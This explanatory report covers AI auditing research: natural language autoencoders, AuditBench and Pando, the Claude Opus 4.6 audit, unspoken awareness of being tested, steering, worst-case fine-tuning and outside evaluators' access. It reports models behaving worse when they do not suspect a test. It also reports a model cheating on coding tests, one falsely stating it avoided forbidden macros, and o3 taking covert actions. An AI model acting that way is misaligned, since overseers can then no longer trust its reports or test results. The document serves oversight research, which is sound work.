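### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes a model's activations without being given questions about them. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short description of it, and a reconstructor predicts the original activation from that description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse.

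Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *z* is the verbaliser's description of *h*, and *R*(*z*) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

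Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and its reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If that is the typical error, and guessing the average gives an error of 0.4, the fraction explained is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.4, or 0.8. The paper's autoencoders explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance.

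The loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model might be thinking about. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much these guesses matter, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. An autoencoder first trained on implausible statements reconstructed activations nearly as well as the others, although 99.3 per cent of the statements it produced were implausible. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the description is correct.

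The Claude autoencoders' descriptions seem to carry information in the ordinary meaning of their words. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which would be surprising if the verbaliser used a private code. But the descriptions often include false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text, because there is no ground truth for claims about what the model believes.

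Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) then tested the tool with AI agents playing the hidden-objective game. The agents could chat with the target, but in the hardest version they had no access to its training data. In that version, neither the tool nor the sparse autoencoder used for comparison had been trained on the Oxford documents. Agents with the tool found the objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without it, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

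In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations, some of which mentioned known biases of reward models. The verbaliser could mention these biases because it had started as a copy of the target and so had its knowledge of the invented study.

This is progress on a task where other tools had mostly failed, but the agents had help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer described individual quirks but never the motive behind them. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

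The tool helped agents find the motive, but they did not find significantly more of the individual quirks with it. When the agents could search only the documents from the target's first stage of training, they found the Oxford study almost at once, and the descriptions were almost a distraction.

Reading activations this way also takes a lot of compute, because each activation produces about 500 tokens of text. Describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine, as Anthropic did when it used the method on Claude Opus 4.6.

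### Comparing tools with and without internal access

An auditing tool can look better than it is if it is tested on a single model that happens to suit it. *AuditBench*, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, uses 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Each behaviour is planted in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

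With ordinary chat alone, one of the agent's ten guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had another language model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. No tool that used activations did as well. One that steered the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

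Internal tools helped the agent most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger kind of training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and didn't use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed that the model represented the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked the model generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might use the same tools more effectively.

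*AuditBench* doesn't measure false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. An auditor who reported ten suspicions about a real model, at most one of them correct, would leave the developer with at least nine false leads to investigate.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the success of prompt-only audits correlated at 0.79 with how often the model stated its planted bias. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviour would carry over to behaviour that arose naturally.

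Comparisons of this kind can also overstate how useful an internal tool is. If prompting alone could have revealed the answer, the tool may have helped only by leading the auditor to ask better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by varying how honestly the models explained themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models explained their rule truthfully, a third gave a false explanation, and a third had no training in explaining it.

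An agent saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict the rest. It could also have the model's explanations or the output of one internal tool for the same ten decisions. The figures are the percentages of correct predictions:

| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanation training | False explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
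| The model's explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Simple gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, based on gradients | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked better than any internal tool. When it gave no useful explanation or a false one, only gradient-based methods helped consistently, by about three to five points.

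The gradient method measures how strongly each fact in the prompt affects the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". If the gradient is large for the car's price and close to zero for its colour, the rule probably uses the price. A sparse autoencoder can show that the model has represented the colour, but a model may represent many facts it doesn't use in its decision. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, after allowing for which fact it was and its value. For the autoencoder and another method that reads activations without gradients, the figure was at most about 2 per cent.

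An actual audit would probably be harder, because these models had only two billion weights and real motives rarely depend on ten neatly labelled facts. Even here, the gradient methods often identified the right facts without recovering the exact rule. When the rule used four facts and the models had not been trained to explain it, every method the agent tried predicted between 57 and 61 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

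## Internal access in audits of frontier models

When a developer audits a frontier model, nobody has planted a behaviour for the auditors to find, so they have no known answer to check their conclusions against. They can only use one method to suggest an explanation and then test it with a second method that could contradict it.

### Reading activations in the Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a short written description, in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases from that audit.

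In one case, early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. When the model was about to answer in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions named the right language well before the model used it and rarely named any other foreign language.

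The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. The descriptions had led to a correct prediction, though only a training run without those examples could prove that they caused the problem.

In another case, testers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum using a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that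 the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph doesn't test that interpretation, because it traces where the number came from, not why the model didn't mention the conflict.

During training, Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The method's descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its written output.

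The researchers tested whether such descriptions reflect something that affects behaviour by giving Opus 4.6 a toy problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding this vector at a single token made odd answers much more common, and it worked better than a random vector. The edit didn't specify a number to output, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward.

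### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, notes in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that the system cards for Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all report models writing that they might be in a test. An auditor can find such remarks by reading the transcripts, but a model may also recognise a test without writing about it.

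One of Anthropic's tests gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and its reasoning did not mention that this might be a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and produced a description for each token. If a language model classified any of the 50 descriptions as referring to a test, they counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 per cent of them.

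The comparison set was 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff working with Claude Code. The model was counted as aware of being tested in two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. The rate of awareness was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.

Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers also changed conditions that should affect that belief. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise. On six evaluations, they also steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was being tested, and measured awareness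 rose and fell as expected.

These checks are good evidence that the measure tracks awareness, but the percentages have no absolute meaning because they depend partly on how many descriptions each transcript has. If the grader wrongly flags one description in 1,000, independently each time, about 5 per cent of transcripts with 50 descriptions will count as aware by mistake, compared with 39 per cent of transcripts with 500 descriptions from the same model.

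The measure can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had stated in writing. One reason is that it sampled only 50 tokens from a reply several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's written suspicions didn't mention a test. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a low reading that the model took the situation to be real.

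Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test would be much simpler. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work. But the model could draw on clues it had not put together at the time, and its answer might not be honest. They also note that linear probes might serve the same purpose as the descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the descriptions as a convenient source of possible explanations for a model's behaviour, which auditors can then test with other methods that may require more resources. They plan to check for unspoken awareness of testing in future pre-release audits.

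### Steering a model away from suspicion

Detecting that a model is aware of being tested doesn't show whether that awareness changed its behaviour. To find out, Anthropic suppressed the awareness and ran the evaluations again. The researchers recorded the model's activations for a prompt saying it was being tested and for a matched control prompt, then used the difference as a steering vector, which they subtracted at every layer. A strength of 1.0 meant subtracting a vector as long as the average activation at the middle layer, and a strength of 0.1 usually left the model coherent.

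The audit tested this steering on nine alignment evaluations. In six, there was almost no awareness to begin with, so there was little to suppress. In the other three, both written and unwritten awareness fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 covers the use of this steering in automated audits, in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, and in tests of deception, flattery and biology knowledge. The biology test is useful because a higher score under steering could be a sign of sandbagging, while a lower one could mean that the steering had damaged the model.

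According to Apollo Research, suppressing awareness of being tested led to some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour in both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The obvious explanation is that the models had behaved better because they knew they were being tested. Another is that a prompt that announces a test may make a model more cautious in general, and subtracting the awareness vector would also remove some of that caution. A random vector of the same length is a good control for general damage, but it can't separate these two explanations. The experiments therefore show that ordinary test results may be too favourable, but not by how much.

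Apollo and OpenAI got a similar result by a different route. They edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and measured how often it then took covert actions:

| Edit to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove remarks about being tested | 13.2 | 24.2 |
| Insert remarks about being tested | 24.5 | 18.6 |

Both changes are what one would expect if awareness improves behaviour. This method has its own weakness, because o3 had to continue from reasoning it hadn't written. But editing text and steering activations are likely to fail in different ways, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Neither experiment was possible with ordinary black-box access.

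### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

A developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to consider what a hostile user could train the model to do. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to train them as a hostile user might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

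OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on hacking puzzles in a programming environment. The resulting models performed worse in both areas than o3, which was itself below the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. Compared with other open models of the time, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

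This kind of test doesn't have to separate elicitation from teaching, because an attacker who has the weights could do either.

The result is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI knows the model well and has far more computing power than most attackers, so its failure to reach the threshold is more informative than a small outside team's would be. But someone with better training data or a later method might get further. The comparison with other open models will also go out of date as those models improve. The tests were proxies for real harm, which the researchers could not measure directly.

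METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a summary of its review of the gpt-oss methodology in October 2025. Such a review can find weaknesses in a developer's method, but it is not the same as an independent team repeating the attack with its own data.

### What the public record leaves open

In these cases, researchers used internal access mostly to read activations, steer them or fine-tune the model. They used gradients to explain the wrong tool result, not to search for a failure. Apollo Research's examples from leading models similarly use probes, steering and written descriptions of activations. One of them, an analysis of Mythos Preview with probes and an activation verbaliser, found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5 per cent and spoken awareness at 0.8 per cent. The Opus 4.6 card also has a section on white-box model diffing, which compares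 the internals of related models.

None of these examples involves a prompt search like GCG, an optimised latent attack or an untargeted search like MELBO. Published results for those methods come almost entirely from open-weight models, many of them small, so it is unclear how a leading closed model would respond. Developers may have run such attacks and kept the results private, since a working attack would be useful to others.

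This gap affects the safety-factor argument. Che and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much as a prompt comes from versions of one model with eight billion weights. To check whether this holds for a frontier model, someone would have to run both kinds of attack on it and publish enough of the scores to compare them.

### Who has access now

In early 2026, outside evaluators could usually do no more than use an unreleased model and read its reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

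Evaluators then argued that they should work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the final version of a model misses anything that goes wrong earlier. A misaligned model could cause harm while the company is using it internally, for instance by interfering with its successor's training. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

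In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with others. Evaluators must not hold shares in the company.

OpenAI followed in November with four groups, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for each group. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further details.

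| Evaluator | Access at OpenAI | A notable limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Sampling from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with transcripts and monitoring records | Covers one training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems; six people for four months | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
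| Transluce | A handful of models with raw reasoning, some internal evaluations and many transcripts; six weeks | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Model internals, studied by interpretability researchers | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Only Goodfire's terms explicitly include work on model internals. Transluce's don't mention weights, activations or gradients. The word "checkpoint" is ambiguous, because a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, but an evaluator may only be able to send it prompts. METR's terms describe sampling, which requires only the ability to send prompts. "Employee-like" access is also unclear, since many employees of an AI company never run code on the weights. A reader would need a list of permitted operations to know whether an evaluator could have run a gradient attack.

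Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Goodfire's analysis could still help OpenAI find problems, but it does less to help outsiders check the company's claims.

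Giving evaluators better access doesn't always improve the evidence available to the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, so readers at least know what kind of evidence they are missing. At OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can see evidence that the public can't.

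### What activations and gradients reveal about the weights

Companies have a real security reason to limit internal access, because activations and gradients can reveal a model's weights. In a toy model where a weight *w* turns an embedding *x* = 2 into an activation *h* = *w* × *x* = 1, anyone who sees *x* and *h* can calculate *w* = *h* / *x* = 0.5. Gradients also reveal *w*, because the backward pass multiplies the gradient at *h* by *w* to get the gradient at *x*. If the gradient of the loss is 0.73 at *h* and 0.37 at *x*, dividing the second by the first gives about 0.5.

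A layer in a real model contains several tables of weights. A table with 384 inputs and 384 outputs holds 147,456 weights. If an auditor could see the table's exact inputs and outputs for 384 sufficiently different tokens, they could solve for every weight with simultaneous equations. This is much harder if the auditor sees only the residual stream between layers, because each update to the stream passes through several tables and some nonlinear steps.

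An auditor can infer part of a model's design from its logits alone. If the model has 384 numbers in its residual stream and a vocabulary of 50,000, each prompt gives a list of 50,000 logits, and every list is a combination of the same 384 patterns, one for each column of the unembedding matrix. After the auditor collects a few hundred lists, each new one is a combination of the earlier ones, and the number of lists this takes gives the width of the residual stream. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier research that used log-probabilities to recover such details, and other work that recovered embedding layers or weights with more access.

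How much information leaks from a model depends largely on what the auditor can take away. A model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits. An interface that returned only one 32-bit loss value per run would need 50 billion runs to return that many bits. If it returned raw activation vectors of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each, 10 million vectors would be enough, and a model with 100 layers produces that many for 100,000 tokens of text. Most of those bits would not be directly usable for copying the weights, but the difference in volume is a reason a developer might let auditors compute gradients on its servers without letting them download the results.

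### Restricted interfaces, on-site work and legal duties

With a restricted interface like this, the auditor could run a latent attack on the developer's servers and receive only the steered replies and the final loss. This would limit exploratory work, because an auditor who finds an odd reply may want to examine activations that the interface doesn't return.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. If a developer could see the questions, it could train on them, and later scores would mean little. Cryptographic methods and secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could in principle protect both sides. But Charnock and colleagues judge that these tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can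 rely on them at scale.

On-site work is more practical today. The company can provide the computers, record what evaluators do, limit their accounts to what the job requires and close those accounts afterwards. Transluce's staff will work on devices OpenAI supplies, and OpenAI must approve each person. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that embedding evaluators can give them deeper access under stronger security controls. If that is right, the arrangements companies set up in late 2026 could support gradient-based tests later, though most of the published terms don't mention such tests.

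Technical controls can't stop an evaluator from remembering what they learned, which matters if the same organisation works for competing companies. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend confidentiality agreements and agreed rules of engagement. These measures take staff time, and the company may have few people with the right experience, so Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards to avoid negotiating each agreement from scratch.

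### Access under the EU code of practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models describes how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act. Apollo Research interprets the code to mean that adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes activations, gradients, logits and written reasoning, where appropriate. The code also requires companies to test for capabilities using methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, including by sandbagging.

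The code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues explain that it can refer to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. They propose matching these standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively, with corresponding amounts of information about the model, and expect the standards to change. Under their interpretation, a company could meet the lowest standard without giving outsiders any activations or gradients.

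The code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. More time would be especially useful for white-box work, because evaluators have to adapt their tools to each new model and can run out of time before trying the method that would have worked, as happened in the sandbagging game.

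Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it. This would cover the steering that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6, and Apollo specifically asks for outside evaluators to be able to steer models away from suspecting a test. But because the rule depends on what the company has chosen to do, a developer that had never run a gradient attack on its own model would not have to let anyone else run one.
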